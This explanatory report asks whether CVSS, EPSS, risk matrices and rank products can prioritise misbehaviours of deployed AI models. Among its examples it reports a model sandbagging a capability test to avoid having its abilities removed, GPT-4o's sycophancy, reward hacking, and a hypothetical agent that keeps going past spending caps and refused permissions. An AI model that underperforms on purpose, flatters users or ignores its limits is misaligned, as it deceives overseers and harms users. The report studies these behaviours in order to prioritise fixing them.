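# Can vulnerability severity scores rank alignment failures in deployed AI models?

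## Severity scores and the model failures they would have to rank

A severity score is a number or grade that expresses how bad a software flaw would be if someone exploited it. Security teams use these scores, often alongside a prediction of how likely an attack is, to decide which flaws to address first. Developers of AI models also have a backlog, made up of reports from users, auditors and in-house testers about chatbots that flatter people, models that do worse on a test than they could, and agents that continue past a limit. Whether the same kind of score, especially one that multiplies likelihood by impact, could rank those reports sensibly depends on what the scores measure and how closely a model's failures resemble software flaws.

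In this report, a *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit. A *misbehaviour* is anything a deployed model does that its developer or user did not intend, whether or not an attacker is involved. A *finding* is one reported vulnerability or misbehaviour that somebody has to prioritise.

### Why there has to be a queue

By the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year, as Cornelißen reported in *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI tools. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's threat researchers recorded 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August.

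No team runs all the affected software, but each team's share of the hundred thousand is still more than it can handle. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches looked at how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), a US government list of flaws that attackers have already used. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that these organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days. The median number of KEV flaws an organization had to patch was only 16. Any sensible ranking would already put those flaws near the top, so part of the problem is a shortage of staff, which no ranking can fix.

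Most of the remaining flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck has evidence that about 1.4% of the year's vulnerabilities (1,363) have been. Estimates vary widely, presumably because sources differ in what they count as exploitation. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) gives 5–7%, while Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026. On any of these figures, a team that works through flaws in arbitrary order spends most of its time on ones nobody will attack.

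Public bodies have started to triage as well. The US standards agency NIST used to add severity scores and product lists to every record in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but kept falling behind. Since April 2026, it has prioritised records that meet certain criteria and labelled the rest "lowest priority" (NIST, 2026). In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and let lower-risk ones wait (CISA, 2026). The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now take reports of low and medium severity in public and keep their private channel for high and critical ones. Over 90% of the submissions they had received in recent years were below high severity.

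### The catalogue, the severity score and the exploit forecast

These counts come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. *About CVE*, from the CVE Program, explains that the records let professionals be sure they are discussing the same issue. Each record's CVE number identifies a flaw but does not rank it. A centre run by the non-profit MITRE manages the programme with US government sponsorship, and more than 400 organizations in 40 countries write the records. The list grew from 321 records in 1999 to over 240,000 by October 2024, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* (2024). The year 2026 alone has therefore added about two-fifths as many records as the first twenty-five years combined.

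Ranking usually begins with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a non-profit association of incident response teams. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it remotely, whether the attack needs special privileges or action by a user, and how much confidentiality, integrity or availability the system loses. A published method turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. In *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*, Gomstyn and Jonker describe these "base" answers as constant over time and across users. Optional questions cover whether attacks are under way and how much the system matters to its owner. Scores in the public National Vulnerability Database (NVD) leave those out because its staff assess only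 the base part, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*. The staff also assume the worst where a vendor withholds information, so a flaw they know nothing about gets a 10.0.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, is a statistical model that estimates each day, for every published CVE, the probability that somebody will observe exploitation activity within the next 30 days. According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, it learns how what is known about vulnerabilities relates to the daily evidence of exploitation. Mertens counts about 1,400 input signals, from databases of attack code to monitoring of criminal forums, and looks up CVE-2026-23099 as an example. On 19 April 2026, its probability was 0.00018, or roughly 1 in 5,600, and about 95% of scored vulnerabilities ranked above it.

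### Severity and risk

*Severity* is how bad a finding would be if it took effect, regardless of how probable that is. *Risk* combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs. People who use CVSS scores to decide what to fix first confuse the two, although FIRST, which owns CVSS, repeatedly warns against this. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". FIRST's *What is EPSS?* gives a similar warning about EPSS, its forecasting system, which "should never be treated as a risk score" because it covers only the threat from attackers and does not account for how exposed a system is or what it is worth. Mertens gives the standard example, in which a flaw scored 9.8 that lies dormant in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

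*Expected harm* expresses risk in real units, such as dollars, by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Suppose one flaw would cost a company $1 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exploited this month, while another would cost $50,000 and has a 1 in 10 chance. The first flaw is more severe, but the second is riskier because its expected harm is $5,000, compared with $1,000 for the first.

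### Three kinds of misbehaviour

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) exempts politeness, warmth, appropriate empathy and genuine agreement, and applies the term only to responses in which affirming the user displaces independent judgement. Under that definition, a response can be sycophantic without containing a false statement. The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

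Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test of what it can do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a clear example in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and a document saying that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove some of the model's abilities. The model then missed questions of a kind it could answer when it had no such reason to fail. The comparison is essential because a low score alone may only mean that a model cannot do the task.

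Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in new conditions pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Langosco and colleagues showed it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a simple platform game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran competently to the right-hand end and often left the coin behind, because it had learned to go right.

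People often confuse goal misgeneralization with *reward hacking*, in which the training reward itself is wrong. In 2016, OpenAI described a boat-racing game whose designers wanted the agent to finish quickly but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over without finishing the race. In the coin game, the designers rewarded what they wanted, but the training levels didn't distinguish getting the coin from running right. A developer facing reward hacking has to correct the reward, whereas one facing goal misgeneralization has to add training situations in which the intended goal and the learned one lead to different behavior.

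### Findings A, B and C

Three invented findings serve as test cases from here on.

Finding A is that a consumer chatbot endorses users' mistaken plans. For example, when a user proposes to put their savings into one stock or to stop taking a prescribed medicine, the chatbot calls it a sound idea. There are a great many such conversations, and most do little damage.

In Finding B, a model underperforms on a dangerous-capability test, such as one that measures how much it could help with a cyberattack. The low score causes harm indirectly, if the developer believes it and releases the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

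Finding C concerns an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. Its developer trained it on tasks where finishing was always permitted, and in use it keeps going after it meets a limit such as a spending cap or a refused permission. This is goal misgeneralization, because the training reward was correct for every task the agent saw. If the training tasks had contained limits and the agent had been rewarded for finishing despite them, the same conduct would be reward hacking. An investigator cannot tell the two apart from the conduct alone and has to look at how the developer trained the agent.

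### How a misbehaviour differs from a vulnerability

Most of the CVSS questions are about an attacker's path into a system. Finding A involves no such path, because a customer asks an ordinary question and gets a bad answer. It would not qualify for a CVE record either, since that requires some impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, as NVD notes, and poor advice affects none of them. Gomstyn and Jonker report that FIRST considers CVSS helpful for some security flaws in AI applications, such as poisoned models or denial of service, but less helpful where the concern is mostly bias, ethics or law. EPSS has the same gap because it is trained on data about attacks. For findings A and C, a developer would need to know how often normal use triggers the misbehaviour. The security vocabulary fits much better when a misbehaviour involves an adversary, such as a person who writes a prompt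 to defeat a model's safeguards.

A given version of a program normally either contains a vulnerability or does not, whereas a chatbot endorses bad plans in a fraction of conversations that varies with the circumstances. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a prompt also contains a claim from an apparently reliable source that contradicts the user, models more often side with the source. The rate for finding A therefore depends on the mix of users and prompts, and on where a rater draws the line between sycophancy and kindness. After a repair lowers the rate, somebody still has to decide whether it is low enough to call the problem fixed.

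Hosted models also differ from ordinary software in scale. Thousands of organizations run their own copies of ordinary software, each with its own exposure, and each has to install the patch, whereas a hosted model is one system that serves everybody. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality when OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared in 2025, so a small change in behaviour reached a great many people at once. Centralization also makes repairs easier. OpenAI started its rollback three days after releasing the update, and no customer had to install anything. That speed depended on having a better version to go back to, which a developer may lack if the fault has been there from the start. Models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are closer to ordinary software in this respect, since a correction does not reach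 the copies people have already downloaded.

The remedies also differ. A software patch typically changes a few lines of code, and although patches do break things, engineers can usually say which parts of the program they touched. Fixing a model's misbehaviour means retraining the model or putting a safeguard around it, and either may change other behaviour. For example, a sycophantic model revises its answer because the user is insistent, but a model should revise its answer when the user supplies relevant new information, and the two kinds of revision seem to share mechanisms. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* warns that interventions against sycophancy risk making models less responsive to context altogether. An external safeguard can have narrower effects. For finding C, a payment system that enforces the cap would stop the overspending whatever the agent tries, but it would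 not enforce the other limits the agent ignores.

### What counts as a good ranking

A score ranks well if fixing flaws in its order removes more expected harm per unit of effort than another order would. Effort can change the result. Suppose the million-dollar flaw from before takes an hour to fix and the $50,000 one takes ten. Fixing the million-dollar flaw then removes $1,000 of expected harm per hour, and fixing the other removes $500, so the million-dollar flaw goes back to the top, which matches the order by severity alone only by coincidence.

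If every fix took equally long, a team would only need to know which finding does more harm. When some fixes take longer than others, the team also needs to know how much more harm it does, because a flaw that takes ten times as long to fix must have ten times the expected harm to get the same priority.

For misbehaviours, the harm removed also has to be a net figure. If retraining against finding A leaves the chatbot ignoring corrections from users who are right, that damage must be subtracted from the benefit. One training run may also address several findings, which makes their costs hard to separate, so it may be more sensible to rank whole runs by everything they are likely to improve or spoil. Finding B raises a different problem, because most of the value of repairing it comes from being able to trust the test when making decisions about other dangers, some of which may not yet be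 on the list.

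## How scores are calculated, and when the arithmetic gets the order wrong

A CVSS base score converts an analyst's verbal answers into a number, using a formula in version 3.1 (2019) and mostly a table in version 4.0 (2023). It doesn't measure expected harm, because it includes neither a probability nor an amount of harm in real units. Engineers outside computer security often rate likelihood and harm on short scales and multiply the ratings, which looks closer to expected harm. This method can also fail badly, and with plausible numbers for findings A, B and C, it ranks the wrong one first.

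### The version 3.1 formula

An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how easy the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be, whether the attack needs preparation, what access rights the attacker already needs, and whether another person must do something first, such as open a file. Three concern how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the affected system loses. The last, which FIRST calls scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond the security mechanism that governs the flawed component, for example from an application to the operating system underneath it.

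FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* attaches a constant to each answer. These are the constants for damage that stays within scope:

| Question | Answers and constants |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | none 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
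| User interaction | none 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability, each | high loss 0.56; low loss 0.22; no loss 0 |

The calculation then has four steps:

- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
- Impact = 6.42 × combined loss
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
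- Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If the impact is 0, a separate rule sets the whole score to 0. The first step gives each additional loss less weight than the one before, so one high loss produces an impact of 3.6, two produce 5.2 and three produce 5.9.

The most common pattern is a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit without preparation, access rights or help from a user, and that gives the attacker complete control of the system. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) reports 9,979 examples among the 73,446 vulnerabilities that NVD had scored under version 3.1 by January 2021. All three losses are high, so the combined loss is 1 − 0.44³, or 0.915, and the impact is 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. Impact and exploitability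 add up to 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8.

If the attack only works when the victim opens a file, the last factor in the exploitability product falls from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability falls to 2.84, and the total of 8.71 rounds up to 8.8, so this one change lowers the flaw's rating from critical to high.

The formula is more complicated when the damage spreads beyond its original scope. Impact becomes 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵, two of the privilege constants change, and the final sum is multiplied by 1.08. The 9.8 flaw would come to 10.7 under this version, but scores are capped at 10. Mell and colleagues point out that the specification gives no reason for the fifteenth power or for most of the other constants.

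### A sum with no probability in it

The CVSS formula adds exploitability and impact, so a score isn't likelihood times impact. Neither number is a probability, and an exploitability of 3.89 doesn't correspond to any number of attacks per month. FIRST does cite likelihood as a reason for one of the constants. Remote attacks score higher than attacks that need physical access because more people could attempt them. But the number of people who could attack is a poor guide to how many will, and under the specification, analysts assume that the attacker has already found the flaw.

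Adding exploitability and impact can rank two flaws in the opposite order from multiplying them. Suppose that exploiting the complete-control flaw required the attacker to be physically present, prepare the attack, already hold administrator rights and get a user to help. Exploitability would fall from 3.89 to 0.12, a 32-fold drop, but the score would fall only from 9.8 to 6.0 because the 5.87 for impact stays in the sum. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read a little confidential data scores 5.3, so it ranks lower. Multiplying exploitability by impact gives 0.7 for the first flaw and 5.5 for the second.

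The CVSS order is defensible as a severity ranking, because complete control of a system is worse than a small leak. But it looks doubtful as a list of what to fix first, because hardly anyone will ever be able to carry out the attack that gives complete control.

The rule about zero impact is needed because the formula adds impact and exploitability. Without the rule, a harmless bug that anyone on the internet could trigger would score 3.9. But the rule has an absurd result when applied to model misbehaviours. Finding A involves none of the three losses, so it scores 0, and would still score 0 if it happened in every conversation.

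Version 3.1 has an optional adjustment that multiplies the base score by up to three factors, one of which reflects how mature the available attack code is. That factor is 1 when working attack code is widely available and 0.91 when nobody has shown that an attack works, so on its own it can lower a 9.8 only to 9.0, which is still critical. Setting all three factors to their minimum lowers the score to 7.8, a drop of about a fifth. By contrast, the EPSS probability that Mertens looked up suggests that the likelihood of exploitation can differ between flaws by a factor of thousands.

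### Version 4.0 and its groups of vectors

The constants in CVSS version 3.1 are based on people's judgements of severity, not on records of attacks or losses. Members of the special interest group that maintains CVSS at FIRST sorted a sample of real vulnerabilities into severity levels. Mathematicians at Deloitte & Touche then adjusted a formula's parameters until its scores roughly matched those levels. They couldn't find a formula that matched all of them, so FIRST accepts scores up to 0.5 outside the intended band.

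For version 4.0, FIRST dropped the formula and recorded expert judgement more directly. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) describes the procedure. A *vector* is one complete set of answers about a flaw, and counting the optional questions about attacks and about the system's importance to its owner, there are about 15 million possible vectors. FIRST sorted them into 270 groups, which it calls MacroVectors, using five characteristics:

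- how easily an attacker can get at the flaw (3 levels)
- whether the attacker has to overcome defences or special conditions (2 levels)
- how much damage the flawed system suffers, given how much its owner depends on it (5 levels)
- how much damage other systems suffer (3 levels)
- whether attackers are using the flaw, somebody has published a demonstration, or neither (3 levels)

Multiplying the numbers of levels gives the 270 groups. Experts compared vectors that represented the groups, and FIRST used their comparisons to order the groups from least to most severe. Experts also chose the boundaries in that order between low, medium, high and critical, keeping them compatible with version 3. Finally, FIRST compressed the groups in each band into the scores available there. The critical band, for example, has eleven scores, from 9.0 to 10.0.

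A calculator looks up the group's score and makes a small deduction for vectors less severe than the worst in their group. If a group scores 8.0 and the next group down on one characteristic scores 7.0, a vector halfway down its group on that characteristic gets a deduction of 0.5 for it. The calculator averages these deductions over the characteristics and subtracts the average from the group's score. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, treats the groups as a decision table in its own software, and this fairly describes how version 4.0 works.

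Version 4.0 avoids some of the arbitrary arithmetic in version 3.1, since experts directly judged whether one kind of flaw was worse than another. The gaps between scores still don't measure differences in harm, because they depend on how many groups FIRST had to fit into a band. Version 4.0 doesn't include a probability either. A published base score treats every flaw as if attackers were already using it, because the question about current attacks defaults to the worst case when nobody answers it. Analysts can also record how much effort a response takes, which matters a great deal when deciding what to do first, but it doesn't affect the score.

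### Testing the formula against its maintainers

Mell and colleagues tested how well the version 3 formula reflects the opinions of its maintainers. They selected the 66 most common vectors, which covered 90% of the vulnerabilities in NVD's version 3.1 data, and recruited 12 members of the CVSS group, all of whom also co-authored the study. A program showed each member two vectors at a time, and the member chose whether the first was much less severe, less severe, equal, more severe or much more severe. The program then built a complete ranking from the answers. Participants were told to use their own opinion, not the existing scores, and took 3.5 hours on average.

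A voting procedure merged the 12 orders into one. When two experts rated a pair of vectors in opposite orders, the procedure counted both votes as votes for a tie. The merged order had 16 levels. The researchers then constructed a set of scores that followed this order while staying as close as possible to the official CVSS scores. The two sets differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Of the 66 vectors, 65 fell into the same severity band under both sets. The exception had an official score of 6.8 (medium) but needed a score of 7.2 (high) to fit the experts' order.

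In their individual orders, two experts disagreed on average about 22.5% of pairs, and ranked 14.4% of pairs in opposite orders. One participant had rated everything backwards, which the researchers corrected. Another finished in 43 minutes, agreed to repeat the exercise, and contradicted the first attempt on 27.9% of pairs. The choice of attempt barely changed the published results because eleven other people were also voting.

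The study is good evidence that the formula reproduces the CVSS group's ranking. Critics had objected that the constants and the fifteenth power had no justification, but a formula can reasonably be opaque if it puts flaws in the right order. The study judged the order by whether it agreed with the CVSS group, whose judgement had also shaped the formula a few years earlier. Nobody checked the formula or the group's judgement against which flaws attackers used or how much damage they did. If the group systematically overrates some type of flaw, the formula can overrate it in the same way and still pass the test.

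The test also checks the order of the scores much better than the distances between them. The experts never had to say whether a 9.8 is twice as bad as a 4.9 or a hundred times as bad. Where they considered several vectors equal, the researchers gave those vectors the median of their official scores, or in some calculations the midpoint between the highest and lowest, and changed that value only if the order required it. 2,430 of the possible vectors with a non-zero score remain untested, although these account for only about a tenth of the vulnerabilities.

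Mell and colleagues agree with critics that arithmetic on ordered categories is invalid in most cases. They defend the scores only for ranking, where a higher score means "more severe" and nothing else. A ranking could be enough for a team whose fixes all take equally long, but not for one that has to weigh harm against effort.

A developer could repeat the exercise for AI models by asking a panel of safety researchers to compare descriptions of misbehaviours in pairs, then fitting a table to their answers. Close agreement between the table and the panel would mean that the table consistently reflects the panel's opinion. It wouldn't be evidence that the panel is right about, for example, how much harm a sandbagged test does.

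### Multiplying ranks

In failure mode and effects analysis, which manufacturers have long used, engineers list the ways a product or process could fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how likely later tests are to miss it. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000, and the failures with the highest numbers get attention first. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, which examines the method as the car industry uses it, calls it well documented and easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

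The method is flawed because it multiplies ordinal ratings. An *ordinal scale* puts levels in order without fixing the distance between them, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication requires those distances to be fixed, as Quality Digest explains in a critique of the method.

When ratings only indicate order, multiplying them can produce a ranking that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. In this example, each failure has two ratings from 1 to 5. Failure X has 2 and 5, for a product of 10, and failure Y has 3 and 3, for a product of 9, so X ranks first. If the five levels are renumbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, they stay in the same order and nothing about the failures changes. But X's product is now 2 × 6 = 12 and Y's is 4 × 4 = 16, so Y ranks first.

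Some comparisons don't have this problem. If one failure rates at least as high as another on every scale, and higher on at least one, it ranks first under any labels that preserve the order. Ordinal ratings can support this comparison, but it can't settle cases where one failure is more severe and the other more frequent, which are the ones people usually need help with.

Risk priority numbers are also less fine-grained than they look. The 1,000 combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products, so dissimilar combinations can share a score. A failure with the maximum severity of 10 and ratings of 2 for occurrence and detection scores 40, below the 64 for a failure rated 4 on all three. According to the vendor Sensemore, the newer handbook from the industry associations AIAG and VDA replaces the product with a lookup table based on all three ratings together, so that "a high severity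 cannot be multiplied away". The table relies on judgements about combinations, as do version 4.0 of CVSS and the decision trees some security teams use. People can inspect those judgements and dispute particular combinations, though the judgements may still be wrong.

### Risk matrices and Cox's result

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and harm on the other. The colour of the cell where the two ratings meet, usually green, yellow or red, gives the priority. Some organizations number the levels and multiply them to choose the colours, while others colour the cells by hand.

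*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes two fuel leaks that a US military standard would rank in the wrong order. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. The first is rated a medium risk because each spill counts as negligible harm, and the second is rated high. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The order is wrong because both leaks get the highest frequency rating, although the first happens 840 times a week and the second only once.

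The fuel example comes from Tony Cox, a risk analyst who worked out in 2008 how general such errors are. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his reasoning. In it, probability and harm each run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. On a graph, points with equal risk form a curve that slopes downwards, because a more harmful event has to be less probable to carry the same risk. The cells have horizontal and vertical borders, so these curves always cut across them. A cell with a higher rating can therefore contain points with less risk than some points in a cell with a lower rating.

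A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In a two-by-two matrix that divides both axes at 0.5, a finding with probability 0.45 and harm 0.95 is medium and one with 0.55 on both is high, although their risks (probability times harm) are 0.43 and 0.30. A matrix also can't order findings within the same cell. Talbot quotes Cox's estimate that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs, for example less than 10%.

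Cox shows that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more harmful findings tend to be the rarer ones. In the same two-by-two matrix, if probability and harm always add up to 0.75, every finding with a medium rating has a risk below 0.125 and every finding with a low rating has a risk above that. For example, a finding with probability 0.4 and harm 0.35 gets a low rating because it is low on both axes, but its risk is 0.14. A finding with probability 0.65 and harm 0.1 gets a medium rating because it is probable, but its risk is only 0.065. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between a medium and a low finding wrong, while a coin flip would get about half of them right.

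Frequency and severity don't fall on a straight line in real queues, so a matrix will rarely be wrong every time. Its practical value depends on how often the two move in opposite directions. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer reproduces, Cox grants that matrices can be very useful when frequency and severity are positively correlated, but warns that negative correlation "may be common in practice".

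There is some reason to expect frequency and severity to be negatively correlated among the misbehaviours of deployed models. A developer is likely to notice anything both frequent and severe before release, or to fix it at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Few people report a misbehaviour that is both rare and trivial. Most of the remaining backlog would then be either frequent and mild, like finding A, or rare and severe, like finding B. The strength of this effect for any real developer has to be measured, so it would be worth plotting the backlog by frequency and severity before relying on a matrix to rank it.

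Cox also asked what a matrix needs to avoid the worst errors. His minimum requirement, weak consistency, is that every point in a red cell carries more risk than every point in a green one. A red cell therefore cannot share an edge with a green one, because a curve of equal risk crossing that edge would leave some green points with more risk than some red ones. This means a matrix needs at least three colours. Cox adds that a steady increase in probability and harm must not jump straight from green to red, and that equal risks should have the same colour as far as a grid allows. Together, the three conditions force the whole left column and bottom row to be green. A three-by-three matrix then has only one possible colouring, with a single red cell in the top right corner.

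Few people seem to follow these rules. A review of petroleum engineers' matrices in JPT, the industry's technical magazine, found inconsistent colouring in most of the papers it examined, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones.

But a matrix that follows the rules must colour its whole bottom row green, because the lowest probability band extends down to zero, where even a catastrophe carries no risk. If five equal bands divide the range from 0 to 1, the lowest covers everything up to 1 in 5. The matrix would therefore colour a misbehaviour green whether it occurs in 1 of 100 conversations or 1 of 1,000,000, however much harm it does. Distinguishing between rare events requires bands whose upper limits grow by a constant factor, such as 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 100, then 1 in 10.

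### The three findings with numbers

The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose finding A, the chatbot that endorses mistaken plans, occurs in 1 of 100 uses and does 1 unit of harm each time. Finding C, the agent that continues past a limit, occurs in 1 of 10,000 uses and does 100 units of harm each time. Finding B, the model that underperforms on a dangerous-capability test, leads to 100,000 units of harm in 1 of 1,000,000 uses.

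The frequency and harm scales both run from 1 to 5, and each tenfold increase adds one level. A frequency of 1 in 1,000,000 gets a 1, and 1 in 100 gets a 5. Harm of 1 unit gets a 1, and harm of 10,000 units or more gets a 5.

| Finding | Frequency per use | Harm in units | Expected harm per use | Frequency rank | Harm rank | Product of ranks | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: endorses mistaken plans | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
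| C: continues past a limit | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| B: underperforms on a test | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

B has ten times the expected harm of A or C, so it should rank first, with A and C tied. Instead, the products rank C first at 9 and tie B with A at 5. Someone working down the list would therefore start with C.

The order is wrong mainly because multiplying ranks gives higher scores to findings in the middle of both scales. With tenfold steps between ranks, frequency and harm ranks of 5 and 1, 4 and 2, 3 and 3, 2 and 4, or 1 and 5 all represent the same expected harm of 0.01, but their products are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Finding A, with constant small harm, and finding B, with rare large harm, both score low because each is extreme on one scale and minimal on the other. The cap on harm also contributes, but less. With a sixth level for harm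 of 100,000 units, B would have a product of 6, still well below C's.

Glen Alleman, who worked on risk management for crewed spaceflight, raises a different objection in a reply to the Eight to Late post. He argues that probability and impact are both distributions, so it is wrong to multiply them as plain numbers. A single figure for harm is enough to calculate expected harm if it is the average per occurrence. But it's easy to enter the typical harm by mistake, and for finding A the difference could be large. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 bad endorsements do 1 unit of harm each and the other does 9,001, perhaps because someone stops taking a vital medicine. The average is then 10 units, which makes A's expected harm 0.1, the same as B's.

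### Adding ranks instead

The best defence of rank scores is that people should be adding the ranks. If every step on a scale stands for the same multiple, the ranks are logarithms, and adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. In the example, the frequency rank is 7 plus the base-10 logarithm of the frequency, and the harm rank is 1 plus the logarithm of the harm. Their sum is therefore 8 plus the logarithm of the expected harm. An expected harm of 0.01 scores 6, an expected harm of 0.1 scores 7, and each extra point means ten times as much expected harm.

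On the capped scales, the sums for A, B and C are all 6. A and C should tie, but B should come first. Its harm of 100,000 units shares the top level with harms of 10,000, and a sixth level would raise its sum to 7. Adding the levels therefore removes the bias towards the middle, but the cap still hides a tenfold difference in harm. A developer worried about rare disasters shouldn't leave the top level open-ended, because the findings that matter most will collect there.

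Adding ranks also lets a developer account for effort, which a CVSS score can't do. If effort is also rated in tenfold steps, subtracting its rank gives an approximate ranking by harm removed per hour. Suppose the harm scale has its sixth level, and fixing B takes 1,000 hours while fixing A takes 10. With effort ranks of 3 and 1, B scores 7 − 3 = 4 and A scores 6 − 1 = 5, so A should come first. The real quantities give the same order, since fixing A removes 0.001 units of expected harm per hour and fixing B removes 0.0001, assuming both fixes work completely.

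This argument doesn't apply to CVSS version 3.1, even though it also adds its two halves, because the halves aren't logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, a condition that makes attacks less likely by a given factor would always subtract the same number of points. In CVSS, before rounding, requiring user interaction subtracts about 1.05 points from the score of the complete-control flaw, but less than 0.05 from the version of that flaw that already needs physical presence, preparation and administrator rights.

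Rounding remains a problem even for well-made logarithmic scales. If each level covers a tenfold range, two findings with the same sum can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm. One finding can even have a lower sum than another but a higher expected harm. For example, a frequency of 9 in 1,000 (rank 4) and a harm of 90 units (rank 2) give a sum of 6 and an expected harm of 0.81, while a frequency of 1 in 100 (rank 5) and a harm of 10 units (rank 2) give a sum of 7 and an expected harm of 0.1. Below the cap, the sums guarantee the right order only when they differ by at least two points.

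Finer steps would reduce the rounding error, but only if the people choosing the levels can tell them apart. Someone who has estimates could avoid rounding by multiplying them directly. Ranks are quick to use and don't suggest more precision than the estimates have, but adding them works only if each step represents the same multiple on both scales. If frequency goes up in tenfold steps and harm in threefold steps, one point of frequency represents as large an increase as about two points of harm, so a plain sum gives frequency too little weight.

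The frequencies also need a common denominator. The ranks above are per use, which works if the three findings concern products that are used equally often. If the consumer chatbot in finding A is used a thousand times as often as the agent in finding C, A's total expected harm is a thousand times C's, and its sum should be three points higher.

The lowest frequency level has the same defect as the highest harm level. If it includes everything rarer than 1 in 1,000,000, finding B keeps a rank of 1 even if its true frequency is 1 in 100,000,000. Its expected harm would then be 0.001, a tenth of that of A or C, and B would belong at the bottom of the list. Adding more levels at the rare end is easy, but a few thousand trouble-free uses can't show which one B belongs in, because they can't distinguish 1 in 1,000,000 from 1 in 100,000,000.

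## How well exploit prediction estimates likelihood

Ranking findings by expected harm requires a likelihood for each one. EPSS publishes daily likelihood estimates for software vulnerabilities, and several groups have tested them against later attacks. In its developers' tests, finding the flaws that attackers used took about an eighth as much work with EPSS as with a CVSS cutoff. Independent tests on newly published flaws were less favourable, although in one of them EPSS still caught about three times as many exploited flaws as CVSS.

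### From attack records to a daily probability

The first version of EPSS is the easiest to follow because it could run in a spreadsheet. Jacobs and Roytman presented it in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* at the Black Hat security conference in 2019. This version uses 16 facts about a flaw to estimate the probability that someone will exploit it within 12 months of publication. The user starts at −6.18, adds the weight of each fact that applies, and converts the total, L, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−L).

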